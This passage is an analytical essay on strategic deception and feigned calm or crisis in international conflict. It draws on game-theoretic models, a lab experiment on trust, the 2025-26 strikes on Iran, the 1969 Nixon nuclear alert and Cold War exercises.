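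Axelrod illustrated the choice with a game of dice. His figures fit a game in which each roll costs $3.50 and the player may stop at any roll and collect $3 per spot. On average, stopping at the first roll earns $7, waiting for a three or better earns $8.25, and waiting for a six loses $3. Waiting for a three or better is the best policy, so the player should pass up small opportunities without holding out for the perfect one.

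Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, turned this into a formula for attacks on computer networks. Let $P$ be the probability that the resource survives another year if its owner doesn't use it, which they call persistence, and $S$ the probability that it survives being used, which they call stealth. Let $w$ be the value today of a dollar next year. The owner uses the resource whenever the stakes $s$ reach a threshold $T$, and gains $G(T)$ on average when it does. The resource is then worth

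$$V=\frac{\Pr(s\ge T)\,G(T)}{1-wP+\Pr(s\ge T)\,w\,(P-S)}.$$

The numerator is the average gain per year while the resource lasts. The denominator is the rate at which the resource's value falls because its owner is impatient and might lose it. High persistence raises the best threshold, and high stealth lowers it. The computer worm Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian centrifuges, relied on four software flaws that somebody might have found and fixed at any time, so Axelrod and Iliev think its owners were under pressure to use it early.

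A reputation for harmlessness lasts for years if its owner does nothing, but a surprise attack destroys it. Take $P=1$, $S=0$ and $w=0.9$. If each year brings stakes of 1 to 6 with equal probability, the formula gives a best threshold of 5. International stakes are more uneven, since a few events matter enormously. If the six possible stakes are instead 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the best policy is to wait for a stake of 32. An opponent following it would behave harmlessly for an average of five years before deceiving.

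An opponent that is saving a surprise for when the stakes are high behaves just like an honest one in small matters. A defender who has correctly predicted its behavior in dozens of them has therefore learned very little about what it will do in a large one. Axelrod warned that leaders may be most overconfident in their predictions when the stakes are high. He also thought better observation technology might increase the potential for deception, presumably because people who can observe more trust what they see, and the opponent can choose what to show them.

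He noted that a long peace weakens the incentive to wait. Important occasions are rare, and the owner may lose the resource before one arrives, so the owner may use it for something smaller, such as misleading the other side about what weapons to buy. He added that negotiators can also weaken the incentive by writing treaties in stages of roughly equal importance, as in some phased withdrawals, so that no single stage is worth a betrayal.

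Axelrod's model assumes that the attacker does not control when the stakes are high. That fits a spy service waiting for a war to start, but a government planning its own war chooses that time, so it can keep behaving harmlessly until its preparations are complete.

### Why a strong state may look weak

A state that looks harmless gets worse terms in a dispute because it seems weak. In the usual theory of crisis bargaining, strong states should therefore show their strength by mobilizing publicly or making threats they would be embarrassed to abandon. An opponent who sees none of this can conclude that the state is weak or not serious.

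*Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2009) begins with a case in which that conclusion was disastrous. In the autumn of 1950, American leaders had to decide whether to advance into North Korea and risk a war with China. China had issued warnings, but it had not visibly mobilized or prepared Beijing for air raids. In late November, the American command estimated that at most about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" faced more than 440,000 United Nations troops, and General MacArthur launched an offensive meant to end the war by Christmas. China had moved over 300,000 soldiers into North Korea, who marched at night and hid by day. Officers were authorized to shoot any man who moved when aircraft appeared.

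In the 1960s, the strategist Thomas Schelling asked why China hid an army that might have deterred the advance if the Americans had seen it. Slantchev answers that a strong state has two incompatible aims. It wants its opponent to think it is strong while they bargain but weak if they fight, because an opponent who expects a weak enemy prepares less.

In his model, one state demands a share of a disputed prize, and the other accepts or rejects the demand. If the second state rejects it, the two go to war, but the second state can first pay to mobilize extra forces. It knows only the probability that the first state is strong, and extra forces are worth paying for only if the first state is strong.

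Suppose that a strong state wins 90% of wars against an unprepared opponent and 60% against a prepared one, while a weak state wins 20% and 10%, respectively. War costs each side 10% of the prize, and preparing costs the opponent another 15% of the prize. The opponent initially believes there is a 40% chance that it faces a strong state.

| | Large demand | Small demand |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the prize demanded | 85% | 47.5% |
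| Chance that the opponent rejects it | 89% | 20% |
| Opponent's state if war follows | Prepared | Unprepared |
| Strong state's chance of winning that war | 60% | 90% |
| Strong state's average result | 54% of the prize | 54% of the prize |

Weak states always make the small demand, and strong ones make it half the time. A small demand therefore lowers the probability that the state is strong from 40% to 25%, which in this example is the threshold at which preparing becomes worthwhile for the opponent. Strong states feign weakness just often enough to keep the opponent at that threshold, much as the attacker does in the alarm game.

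Here a strong state makes a small demand in the hope that it will be rejected, because fighting an unprepared opponent is worth 80% of the prize to it and acceptance only 47.5%. In other versions of the model, the strong state settles for less in a peaceful deal, so a modest demand doesn't prove that an ambush is coming.

Slantchev finds, surprisingly, that strong states feign weakness less often when the opponent gains more by preparing against them, even though catching the opponent unprepared is then worth more to them. The opponent knows what is at risk and prepares on weaker suspicion. If a strong state in the example were certain to beat an unprepared opponent, it would feign weakness 30% of the time instead of 50%. Reducing the cost of preparing from 15% to 13% of the prize has a similar effect, bringing the figure down to about 26%.

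The model explains how China could have preferred deterrence and still hidden its troops, but it can't establish that China preferred deterrence. Some historians think its leaders wanted the war, which would explain the secrecy without the model. Others think its threats were credible and Washington wrongly dismissed them. In either case, the lack of visible mobilization was weaker evidence of Chinese restraint than the Americans thought, because an opponent planning a surprise attack would have hidden its mobilization.

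### Deceptions that fit what people already believe

China's concealment also reinforced what the Americans were already inclined to believe. *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* (Heuer, 1981) draws on experimental psychology to argue that reinforcing a target's beliefs is much easier than changing them. People adjust their first estimates too little, and intelligence arrives in small pieces that analysts can fit one at a time into what they already think. Security leaks do less harm to a deception than planners fear, because the target explains them away.

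Heuer, who had worked for the CIA, gives an extreme example from the Second World War. British intelligence controlled several German spies and tried to expose one of them as a traitor, hoping the Germans would trust the others more. However blatantly he acted, the Germans kept believing he was loyal.

He also cites Barton Whaley's study of 68 cases of strategic surprise or deception between 1914 and 1968. Deception succeeded in 91% of the cases where somebody tried it, and 79% of the cases exploited the target's preconceptions. These figures support Heuer's claim less than they seem to, because they don't show how often deception succeeded without exploiting preconceptions. That rate could be as low as 57%, if every deception that exploited preconceptions succeeded. It could also be 91%, in which case preconceptions made no difference. The overall success rate is probably too high as well,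 because historians are more likely to notice deceptions that worked.

Whaley found ten cases in which a side learned of the enemy's detailed plans before an attack. The recipients believed all five sets of fake plans and rejected four of the five real ones as fakes. Ten cases are few, but they suggest that general suspicion of deception is a poor defense. Heuer's explanation is that suspicious analysts discard evidence that doesn't fit their expectations, which in a feigned calm is the evidence of attack. In November 1977 Israeli military intelligence, which Egypt had deceived four years earlier, judged that President Sadat's announced visit to Jerusalem was probably a cover for another attack, but Sadat came and made peace.

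Heuer thought that the staff of a warning center would be hard to lull. They train to recognize an attack and rehearse it constantly, so an attack comes to mind easily and they will tend to overestimate its probability. He expected that an opponent could overcome this mainly by causing repeated false alarms, until the memory of recent ones competed with the rehearsed attack.

### An experiment with one round that matters

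In *An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust*, Ettinger and Jehiel (2016) tested how well people handle an opponent who behaves honestly until the stakes rise. The participants, mostly undergraduates, played in a Paris laboratory. Each game had twenty rounds and paired one sender with one receiver. In every round the sender saw whether a hidden number was 0 or 1 and reported it, truthfully or not. The receiver then guessed a value between 0 and 1 and earned more the closer the guess was to the hidden number. Afterwards the receiver learned whether the report had been true. The fifth round counted five times as much as any other.

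A fifth of the senders were machines that always told the truth. The rest were people who earned more the further the receiver's guesses were from the truth. They had to lie in about half of the twenty rounds but could choose which ones. Receivers knew the proportion of machines and the overall rate of lying, though in the basic version nobody told them what the human senders wanted.

A human sender can tell the truth for four rounds to pass for a machine, then lie in the fifth. If all human senders did this, receivers would stop trusting anyone in round five. So in equilibrium, human senders use this strategy only about 15% of the time, and it earns no more than lying earlier. In practice, they used it 27.5% of the time, and it earned them 362 points over the first five rounds, compared with 297 for those who lied earlier.

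It worked because most receivers did not expect it. Ettinger and Jehiel looked at 125 cases in which a receiver had seen four true reports in a row. In 59% of them, the receiver's trust in the sender kept growing through round five. In 24%, it grew for four rounds and fell in the fifth. These more cautious receivers averaged 701 points over the first five rounds, while those whose trust kept growing averaged 627. A receiver who ignored every report and always guessed one half would have earned 675, more than the trusting receivers did.

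To explain this, Ettinger and Jehiel used a theory of what they call coarse reasoning. A coarse reasoner knows how others behave on average over a group of situations and treats every situation in the group as typical. Here such a receiver knows that human senders lie half the time and assumes that they are equally likely to lie in every round. A human would then tell the truth four times in a row with probability 1/16, so after four true reports the receiver puts the chance that the sender is a machine at

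$$\frac{0.2}{0.2+0.8\times\frac{1}{16}}=80\%.$$

About half of the senders who told the truth in the first four rounds lied in round five, although the receiver estimated the probability of a lie at only 10%. The receiver's averages and use of Bayes' rule are correct, but the estimate applies a lie rate from all twenty rounds to the one round in which the opponent most wants to lie.

A sender who understands this gives up a few points early to gain many more later. Against a fully coarse receiver, a sender who lies at once earns about 236 points over the first five rounds, while one who waits until the fifth round to lie earns about 441. Ettinger and Jehiel found that the results fit well if a quarter of senders and a quarter of receivers reasoned strategically and the rest reasoned coarsely.

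Ettinger and Jehiel set out the theory earlier, in *Towards a Theory of Deception* (2005), using a tale from the Brothers Grimm. A goat tells her seven children that they can recognize the wolf by his rough voice and black feet. The children turn him away twice, telling him each time what gave him away, and he comes back with a soft voice and white feet. Visitors with a soft voice and white feet are rarely wolves, but the children should have treated this one differently because the wolf now knew the test.

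Variations on the experiment show how far the result extends. The table gives the payoffs for the first five rounds.

| Version | Senders using the trick | Earned by the trick | Earned by lying earlier | Cautious receivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 27.5% | 362 | 297 | 24% |
| Only 10% of senders are machines | 25% | 355 | 297 | 25% |
| Round five counts ten times | 19% | 675 | 403 | 30% |
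| Receivers know what senders want, first two games | 21% (all five games) | 386 | 278 | 17% |
| Receivers know what senders want, last three games | 21% (all five games) | 285 | 298 | 31% |
| Game ends after round five | 5% | 353 | 316 | 18% |

Knowing that the sender was an adversary did not help inexperienced receivers at first, but it helped them learn, and after two games the trick no longer benefited the sender. Experience of deception also helped in the basic version, but only 36% of receivers who had met a sender using the trick were cautious, compared with 18% of those who had not.

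The last row is a problem for the theory. When the game ended at round five, hardly anyone used the trick, and Ettinger and Jehiel say they have no good explanation. Perhaps a final round looks so obviously dangerous that senders expect receivers to be on guard. If so, feigned calm should work best when the important day looks like one in a continuing series, as in talks with another session scheduled.

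### The strikes on Iran in June 2025 and February 2026

Israel attacked Iran early on Friday, 13 June 2025, two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet in Oman to discuss Iran's nuclear program. Israeli aircraft hit about a hundred targets, and the dead included the chief of the armed forces and leading nuclear scientists.

Berman's *How an Israeli-American deception campaign lulled Iran into a false sense of security*, published in The Times of Israel, cites an unnamed Israeli official who said the calm of the preceding week was partly manufactured. On Monday Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, decided to go ahead with the attack and spoke with President Trump for 40 minutes. Officials then leaked that Trump had told him to drop the idea while talks continued, which the Israeli official said was untrue. On Tuesday Netanyahu announced progress in talks about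 hostages in Gaza, which puzzled foreign officials who knew of none. Israel also announced that two senior figures would travel to meet the American envoy before Sunday's session, though no such meeting was ever scheduled. Netanyahu's office let it be known that he would not cancel his weekend vacation, and preparations for his son's wedding the following week went on as planned.

The official said that Trump "played the game together with Israel". Just Security's *The Israeli Strike on Iran the U.S. Saw Coming, but Couldn't Stop* (2025) instead attributes Trump's contradictory public statements that week to poor coordination in Washington. At one point he dismissed an imminent attack, and at another he said it "could very well happen". The article blames Iran's surprise on overconfidence. Israel had signaled its readiness for months, and in the last days the United States moved forces and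 evacuated diplomatic staff. Iran may have assumed that Israel would not attack without American participation, or that Iran's deepest sites were too well protected to be worth attacking.

The official had reasons to exaggerate, since a planned deception makes a success look more impressive and ties Washington to it. Some of the details can be checked, though, such as the trip that never happened. Israel had also done something similar before. Berman recalls that in December 2008 it announced that it would open border crossings into Gaza and that its prime minister would discuss the tension with Hamas on Sunday, but it attacked on Saturday. A deception that suggested there would be no attack before Sunday would have worked best on a government that already thought an attack unlikely, so the two readings are compatible.

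American aircraft joined in later that month and struck Iran's nuclear sites. Talks resumed in 2026, with Oman mediating. The delegations met in Geneva on 26 February, and the mediator spoke of significant progress. Gulf Today's *US and Iran hold another round of nuclear talks in Geneva* (2026) reports that Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a research organization, called the American team's return for a second session that day a sign of enough common ground. PBS News Hour's *No deal reached as U.S.-Iran talks conclude but mediator says progress made* reports Iran's announcement that technical talks would begin in Vienna on Monday and that another political round would be scheduled in about a week. The United States and Israel attacked on Saturday, 28 February.

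This calm was only partial. The United States was openly gathering aircraft and warships, and Africanews' *Iran-US negotiations in Switzerland end without deal, more talks ahead* (2026) described another war as still a danger. The Israeli official described the events of June as a deception, but no participant has said this of the February talks. The Americans may have negotiated in earnest and then decided that the gap was too wide. Their motive hardly mattered for Iran's next estimate, because twice within nine months an attack had come a few days before a scheduled meeting.

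About three weeks into the war, Washington proposed talks in Islamabad and sent Iran a 15-point plan through mediators. Iranian officials told the mediators that Trump had tricked them twice and that "we don't want to be fooled again", according to a source quoted in Axios' *Iran suspects Trump's peace talk push is another trick*. They pointed to the American reinforcements heading to the region. Trump's advisers thought the reinforcements showed that he was serious and meant to negotiate from strength. The White House suggested sending Vice President Vance as proof of good faith.

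Bayes' rule shows how a calming signal loses its effect after attacks follow it. Suppose an analyst in Tehran had believed before June 2025 that talks would be scheduled in one out of five cases when an attack was planned and three out of five when none was. Scheduled talks would then have cut the odds of an attack by two-thirds, lowering a 20% estimate to about 8%. If the analyst gave the one-in-five figure the weight of five observed cases, two attacks with talks pending would raise it to three in seven. Scheduled talks would now lower a 20% estimate only to 15%. An analyst who concluded that this opponent always schedules talks before attacking would treat them as a warning and raise the estimate to 29%.

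The Iranian officials' reaction in March looks closer to the second analyst's, though the comparison is rough because the war had already begun and the question was whether talks would serve as cover for an escalation. It also fits the laboratory result that people grow more cautious after someone has deceived them. But many receivers in the laboratory remained trusting after one deception, and in Iran's case a similar sequence happened again eight months later. A calming signal can apparently work again after being used once to deceive, at least when the defender has its own strong reasons to want the talks.

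A side that uses up its adversary's trust in a surprise attack also lacks that trust when it wants a real agreement. Axelrod's formula leaves this out, since it counts only the later surprises that the attacker gives up. Iran did return to negotiations. The Week's *Nuclear inspections, frozen assets, Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports a first round in June that both sides called constructive, amid deep distrust. Ravid (2026) noted in *Why Washington and Tehran keep talking past each other* that there was still no peace agreement in early October. Later that month, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that Tehran would not trust Washington in negotiations, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *'We have no trust in the Americans'* (2026).

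The two sides also disagreed about inspections, sanctions and control of the Strait of Hormuz, so distrust can't account for the whole deadlock. Governments also have reasons to advertise their distrust while they bargain. Attending talks does not require trust. Iran could no longer treat scheduled talks as a reason to relax, but it could still send negotiators while keeping its commanders out of their homes.

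### A nuclear attack without a crisis

A nuclear attack in a period of calm, which planners call a "bolt out of the blue", would be the extreme case of this strategy. In calm times, bombers are on their bases and some missile submarines are in port, so a sudden strike would destroy more of them than a strike after weeks of alert. Warning crews would also have the least reason to believe signs of an attack on their screens.

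Frank Nuño, an American naval officer, and Vaughn Standley, who managed research on detecting nuclear explosions from space, argued in *Bolt Out of the Blue* (War on the Rocks, 2018) that an enemy could exploit this disbelief. The article opens with the two privates who saw the Japanese aircraft on radar on the morning of Pearl Harbor. They checked the equipment, found no fault and reported the largest group of planes one of them had ever seen. Headquarters told them the planes were friendly bombers.

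Nuño and Standley describe two ways an enemy could encourage the same reaction today. It could supply a harmless explanation, for example by spreading a story that a large high-altitude explosion was a meteorite. It could also secretly cause false alarms in advance, so that officers who had suffered for an earlier mistake would hesitate to declare an emergency. The second method requires no tanks or exercises because the alerts are staged within the warning system itself.

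With a prior of one in 100,000, a single alarm from the imaginary sensor leaves the chance of attack at 9%, but if a second, independent sensor also sounds an alarm, the odds of attack rise to about 980 to 1. A low prior in calm times therefore does little to protect an attacker as long as the crews believe that the two sensors fail independently. If puzzling false alarms have convinced them that a single fault sets off both sensors once in 100,000 quiet hours, a double alarm has a likelihood ratio of about 98,000 instead of 98 million, and the odds of a real attack are about even. An attacker would gain far more by making the crews doubt that the sensors fail independently than by persuading them that war is unlikely.

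Nuño and Standley's account of skeptical crews seems to contradict Heuer's expectation that warning staffs will see attacks too readily. The crews' training may explain the difference. According to Nuño and Standley, exercises usually begin with a political quarrel that worsens until commanders raise the alert level and extra staff arrive, and missiles are launched only after that. Crews also practice launches without notice, but many treat these as a chore because they don't believe in the scenario. A crew trained this way would find an attack much easier to imagine during a crisis than on an ordinary morning. Nuño and Standley rely on their own observations and don't measure how crews respond, so the size of the problem is unknown. They recommend unscripted exercises in which a team playing the enemy combines a surprise strike with false information and cyberattacks.

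Timothy McDonnell, then a doctoral candidate at MIT, replied within weeks. In *Prove It* (McDonnell, 2018), he argued that the risk of such an attack was probably not significant. He wrote that American submarines could destroy any attacker even if the bombers and land-based missiles were gone, and that confusion among the warning crews might delay retaliation somewhat but would not prevent it. He also thought that training crews to respond promptly to surprise could make them too ready to believe a false alarm. He considered this the more tangible danger because of the history of false alarms, including the one caused by a faulty chip in June 1980. He wanted advocates of prompt launch to produce evidence for the threat and compare the two risks, which the government's 2018 review of nuclear policy had not done.

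McDonnell thus assumes the firmly deterred opponent described in the second section, for whom a very low prior in calm times is correct. This assumption is persuasive for an attack meant to disarm the United States, but less so when the opponent overestimates what a first strike would achieve or when the defender's forces are small enough for one strike to destroy.

His objection to the training applies mainly to launching missiles. Nuño and Standley's exercises could teach crews to report a strange signal promptly and say how sure they are, without changing the launch threshold. On a quiet day, a crew's disbelief would be most likely to delay responses with a low threshold, such as moving leaders to safety or getting aircraft off the ground.

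## Feigning a crisis so that alarms are believed too readily

An opponent can also raise the defender's assumed rate of attack by acting as if it were about to attack when it has no plan to. The defender then believes alarms on weaker evidence. The imaginary missile sensor from the first section has a likelihood ratio of 9,900, so with prior odds of one in a million, a false alarm leads the defender to estimate a 1% chance of attack. If a feigned crisis raises the prior odds to one in 1,000, the same false alarm from the same sensor gives odds of 9,900/1,000, or 9.9 to 1, which is a 91% chance of attack.

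Only a serious crisis gets that far. A one in 1,000 chance of attack every hour for thirty days adds up to about an even chance of attack. The table also covers milder crises. Its last column assumes that a second, independent sensor should have detected the missiles by then but has not.

| Prior odds of attack in any hour | Chance of attack within 30 days | Chance that an alarm is real | Same, if the second sensor shows nothing |
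|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.07% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.7% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 7% | 50% | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51% | 91% | 9% |

The second sensor is the main protection against a feigned crisis, but a crisis can weaken that protection because NORAD's formula let strategic intelligence replace one sensor. According to Barrett and colleagues, NORAD also treated an unexplained sensor outage in a crisis as a sign of attack, because it worried about saboteurs and jamming. Russian procedures seem to have been similar. In a crisis, satellite confirmation might matter less, and the system could send a "missile attack" signal on radar data alone, though with somewhat stricter criteria for identifying the missiles.

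Suppose a radar fails in one quiet hour out of 1,000, and saboteurs would disable it in half of all attacks. An outage is then 500 times as likely during an attack as in a quiet hour. In calm times, when the defender puts the prior odds of attack at one in a million, an outage implies a 0.05% chance of attack. If a feigned crisis raises those odds to one in 1,000, the same outage implies a one in three chance. A thirty-day crisis has about an even chance of including such an outage by accident.

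### What an opponent could gain

The most obvious gain is a concession. A government that thinks war is close may give something up to avoid it.

The opponent can also make the defender spend money and wear out its forces. Bomber crews waiting on the runway are not training. The feigning side can bear this burden too. Krepon (2015) recounts in *Nuclear Weapons and Nixon's Madman Theory* that when the United States raised its readiness as a signal in 1969, field commanders objected that the measures would degrade their pilots' skills.

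A third gain from feigning a crisis is information about the defender. A defender that expects an attack switches on radars it normally keeps silent, moves missiles to their wartime positions and uses its emergency communications. The opponent can record all of this and use it later, even if the defender makes no mistake.

Finally, a feigned crisis can discredit the warning system in preparation for a real attack. A worried defender usually makes its sensors more sensitive. Suppose it adjusts the imaginary sensor to miss fewer attacks, which raises the false alarm rate from 0.01% to 0.1% of quiet hours. A ninety-day crisis will then produce about two false alarms, where the old setting would probably have produced none. The crews learn from experience that the sensor's likelihood ratio is about 990. Technicians restore the old setting after the crisis, but the crews may go on assuming the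 lower ratio. If so, an alarm in the next crisis that should make them 91% confident of an attack will make them only 50% confident.

The experiments on warning fatigue suggest that crews would also respond less for reasons unrelated to arithmetic. An opponent could therefore feign a crisis and get the same result as a series of staged alerts, because a sensor on a sensitive setting produces false alarms by itself. But the opponent first has to get through the crisis, when the defender is most likely to believe a false alarm. Against a conventional army, the worst result is probably an unnecessary mobilization or perhaps a border clash.

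### The risk of provoking a nuclear strike

An adversary that feigns a crisis with a nuclear power risks provoking a nuclear strike. Over a thirty-day crisis, the hypothetical sensor has a 7% chance of raising at least one false alarm. Such an alarm would put the odds of a real attack at 9.9 to 1, just below the launch threshold of ten to one in the first section's example. The threshold may also fall in a crisis, because a leader who thinks war is coming anyway loses less by launching on a mistaken alarm.

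Let $K$ be the value of the concession, $q$ the amount by which the feint raises the chance of getting it, $W$ the loss from nuclear war and $r$ the added risk of war. The feint is worthwhile only if

$$qK > rW.$$

If leaders would launch on one in a hundred such alarms, $r$ is 0.07%, and even a guaranteed concession would have to be worth more than 1/1,400 of the loss from a nuclear war. If they would launch on half of them, the average of the range that Barrett and colleagues assumed, the concession would have to be worth 1/29 of that loss, and the stakes in few disputes come close to that.

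Feigning a crisis is more dangerous if the opponent plans to strike first once it is convinced that an attack is coming, since it may not wait for a sensor alarm. According to Blackwell's *Cognitive Hyper-Dissonance* (2020), the scripts of Soviet exercises almost always had Soviet forces launch a preemptive nuclear strike as soon as their intelligence concluded that NATO was about to decide on one.

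A rational state might still feign a crisis if its target had no nuclear weapons, or had forces secure enough that it would never launch on warning. A government facing certain defeat might also accept a risk it would otherwise refuse. Probably more often, the feigner thinks it can control how worried the defender becomes. If the defender puts the odds of attack at one in 10,000 before an alarm, the alarm means a 50% chance of attack. That is ample reason to get bombers into the air, but far from enough to launch. To keep the defender's estimate at that level, though, the feigner has to know it to within a factor of ten, and the defender may not know it that well itself.

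In Thomas Schelling's account of brinkmanship, a state puts pressure on its opponent by deliberately letting a situation get somewhat out of hand, so that either side might stumble into war, for example through a false alarm. Kalanyos (2025), in *What Luck Has to Do With It*, objects that this theory treats the danger as something leaders can perceive and manage, when part of it is unknown to everyone. The objection matters for feigned crises because a leader who feigns one cannot know how often the other side's sensors fail.

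A third state that wants two nuclear powers to fight or exhaust each other has different incentives, since it does not bear most of $W$ and may count part of it as a gain. It would still suffer from fallout, the collapse of trade, and reprisals if either side discovered its role. It is also badly placed to create the crisis because it commands neither side's forces. But it could wait until a real quarrel has raised both sides' priors and then cause an alarming event.

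Barrett and colleagues model one such event, a terrorist nuclear explosion that the victim mistakes for an attack by the other superpower. They needed three probabilities: that the explosion would be in the United States or Russia, that it would resemble a state's attack, and that officers would then refer it to the leaders who decide on a launch. They had no data on any of these and gave each an average of one half, which makes the probability of all three about one in eight. They call the values somewhat arbitrary.

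### The secret alert of October 1969

The best-documented attempt to make a nuclear opponent expect an attack was by the United States. In 1968 Richard Nixon told his aide H. R. Haldeman that he wanted the North Vietnamese to believe he might do anything to stop the war, and called this his "Madman Theory". Nixon had been vice president to Eisenhower, who believed that a nuclear threat had helped end the Korean War. The historians Burr and Kimball (2015) note that in 1965 State Department staff searched for evidence of that threat and found no record of anything so specific.

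Soon after Nixon took office, the Joint Staff at the Pentagon drew up ways to frighten Hanoi with operations that could be "actual or feigned". One was a visit to the Far East by experts in chemical, biological and radiological weapons, accompanied by a diplomatic hint. Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, chose something less dramatic, and that spring the navy began practicing mine-laying in the Philippines so that North Vietnam would think the United States was about to mine its main port, Haiphong.

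North Vietnam made no concessions, but when two investigators for a US Senate subcommittee learned that the navy had shipped 1,000 mines to the Philippines, they suspected that Nixon was going to escalate the war. Naval officers told them that the training was routine. The officers were protecting a secret, but the same explanation would have reassured a North Vietnamese spy.

Nixon next threatened Hanoi with "measures of great consequence and force" unless the peace talks made progress by 1 November. His staff planned a campaign of bombing and mining, and some planning papers included nuclear strikes on mountain passes and railways. In October he dropped the plan, partly because of antiwar demonstrations, and ordered a worldwide nuclear alert instead.

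The American nuclear alert of 1969 ran from 13 to 30 October. Burr and Kimball describe the measures in *Nixon's Nuclear Ploy* (2002). The Strategic Air Command stopped training flights and put more bombers on ground alert, some units kept radio silence, and the navy sent as many missile submarines to sea as it could. Warships maneuvered in the Gulf of Aden and the Sea of Japan. In the last days, bombers carrying nuclear weapons flew patrols over eastern Alaska. The Pentagon left the formal alert level unchanged.

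Defense Secretary Melvin Laird assured Nixon that the actions would be "discernible to the Soviets but not threatening", according to the Department of Defense's *Test of U.S. Military Readiness* (1969). The planners were aiming for the middle rows of the table. In his October *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff*, General Earle Wheeler explained to Laird that later actions would send stronger signals. The planners ruled out extra reconnaissance flights along the Soviet border because an incident was too likely.

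High Heels, an annual exercise in nuclear command, was due to start at the same time as the alert. An official at the Defense Intelligence Agency warned that Soviet listeners might pick up a practice message about using nuclear weapons while watching real American forces go silent and prepare. He also feared that the exercise traffic would delay reports of the Soviet reaction. Laird wanted to postpone the alert, but Kissinger refused, so the Pentagon limited High Heels to officials in the Washington area.

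The commanders carrying out the alert did not know what it was for. If Soviet forces had gone on alert in response, American crews would have seen a Soviet build-up without knowing that their own side had provoked it, and might have raised their estimate of the chance of attack.

### What Moscow noticed

The State Department's *Editorial Note* shows that a week into the alert, Laird's staff were still asking whether the Soviet Union or North Vietnam was detecting it and whether the risks were manageable. The fullest answer is in a CIA memorandum of 27 October 1969, *Possible Communist Reactions to US Military Readiness Tests*. The agency had watched Soviet and Chinese forces for two weeks and found only a few unusual actions. It thought only one was clearly related to the American measures, and even that might have been a response to particular exercises or to tension in the Middle East.

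Two Soviet missile ships had turned around in the Red Sea on 21 October, probably in part because of the American ships in the Gulf of Aden. But Somalia's president had been assassinated days earlier and there was a coup there on the 21st, so the Soviet navy also had local reasons to move. Another Soviet action had begun less than two hours after the American bombers stopped flying, and the CIA doubted that it was a reaction. The Soviet Union had not ordered a general alert, and neither its press nor its diplomats had mentioned the American alert.

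China had gone on alert, and the CIA could not determine why. It may have been reacting to the talks on the Sino-Soviet border dispute, which opened on 20 October, or to an American readiness test, which newspapers had reported after warships suddenly broke off port visits. If it was reacting to the test, the United States had worried a country that the signal was not meant for.

Burr and Kimball found no sign in Soviet memoirs that Moscow knew of the alert. Krepon, reviewing their book, writes that the Kremlin noticed and responded quietly, and that Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, correctly took Nixon's mixed messages for a bluff. Both accounts could be right, since the Soviet navy certainly saw some American ships, and Dobrynin could have dismissed Nixon's spoken threats without knowing that any bombers were on alert.

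The design probably explains the failure. Krepon argues that the White House could not frighten Moscow enough without also frightening the American public and its allies. It therefore chose actions that the United States might also take in peacetime, during its autumn exercises. If those actions were twice as likely before an attack as in an ordinary October, they would have doubled the Soviet prior, and a false alarm would have implied a 2% chance of attack instead of 1%. The 91% example requires a thousandfold increase in the prior.

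Historians also disagree about the purpose of the 1969 nuclear alert. The Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* (2011) reports that State Department historians with access to the full classified record could not determine it. The United States may have wanted to make Moscow put pressure on Hanoi, or to deter a Soviet strike on Chinese nuclear sites, which American intelligence thought Soviet leaders were considering. General Wheeler complained to Laird afterwards that he could not judge the operation's success because its objectives were "unknown".

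Most historians of the episode find the evidence for the Vietnam explanation stronger. The White House wanted a plan to show that the United States was getting ready for any eventuality around 1 November, its deadline for Hanoi, and Haldeman's diary records that Kissinger hoped to "jar" the Soviets and North Vietnamese. If the purpose was instead to protect China, the alert was closer to an ordinary deterrent warning than to a feigned crisis.

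### Exercises as signals

Misread exercises are far more common than feigned crises. The United States and the Soviet Union held more than 200 nuclear exercises on land between 1950 and 1990. Blackwell, at the US Institute for Defense Analyses, compared plans, reports and intelligence assessments from both sides and concludes that the intended message "was rarely received", while unintended messages were common. This is a judgment about the whole period, because the records do not allow him to compare what one side meant by a particular exercise with how the other side interpreted it.

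Some misunderstandings made war look easier to avoid, while others made it look closer. American troops found during exercises that two of their small nuclear weapons, a demolition charge and a recoilless rifle, were almost useless, but Soviet observers of the same exercises became convinced that both were highly effective. Soviet planners also saw NATO exercises repeatedly turn nuclear, and concluded that a real war in Europe would do so quickly. Soviet scenarios always began with a NATO attack, but this never persuaded Western governments that Soviet aims were defensive.

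This record suggests that it is hard to feign a crisis of a chosen size. Even after decades of practice, neither superpower could predict what the other would learn from an exercise.

### Flights and naval exercises near the Soviet Union

In 1981 the United States started using the kind of flights that planners had rejected as too risky in 1969. Benjamin Fischer, a CIA historian, reconstructed the program in a 1997 study, *A Cold War Conundrum*, largely from former officials' public statements. American bombers flew over the North Pole toward Soviet territory, and fighter-bombers approached the Soviet borders in Europe and Asia. They turned back at the last moment. The flights came at irregular intervals, sometimes several in a week followed by a pause. Soviet forces switched on their radars and put units on alert. In the spring of 1983, the US Pacific Fleet held a large exercise near the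 Kamchatka peninsula, and navy aircraft flew over a small Soviet-held island in the Kurils.

According to Fischer, the main purpose was to keep the Soviet side guessing, and the flights also looked for gaps in its warning system. The pressure was real and yielded information, but this was not quite a feigned crisis, because Washington made no demand, set no deadline and did not pretend that war was coming.

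The worst consequence may have been indirect. On 1 September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed over Soviet territory, killing all 269 people on board. According to Simon Miles's *The War Scare That Wasn't*, the head of Soviet foreign intelligence, Vladimir Kryuchkov, told Erich Mielke, the head of East Germany's security service, that "everything pointed" to a reconnaissance flight. Air defense officers who had dealt with two years of American intrusions had good reason to expect another. It is uncertain how much this expectation contributed to the shootdown, but the mechanism is the same as in the 91% example, with an airliner in place of a sensor error. In November the Soviet leadership decided not to shoot down the next foreign aircraft that strayed across the border.

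### The Soviet search for signs of a first strike

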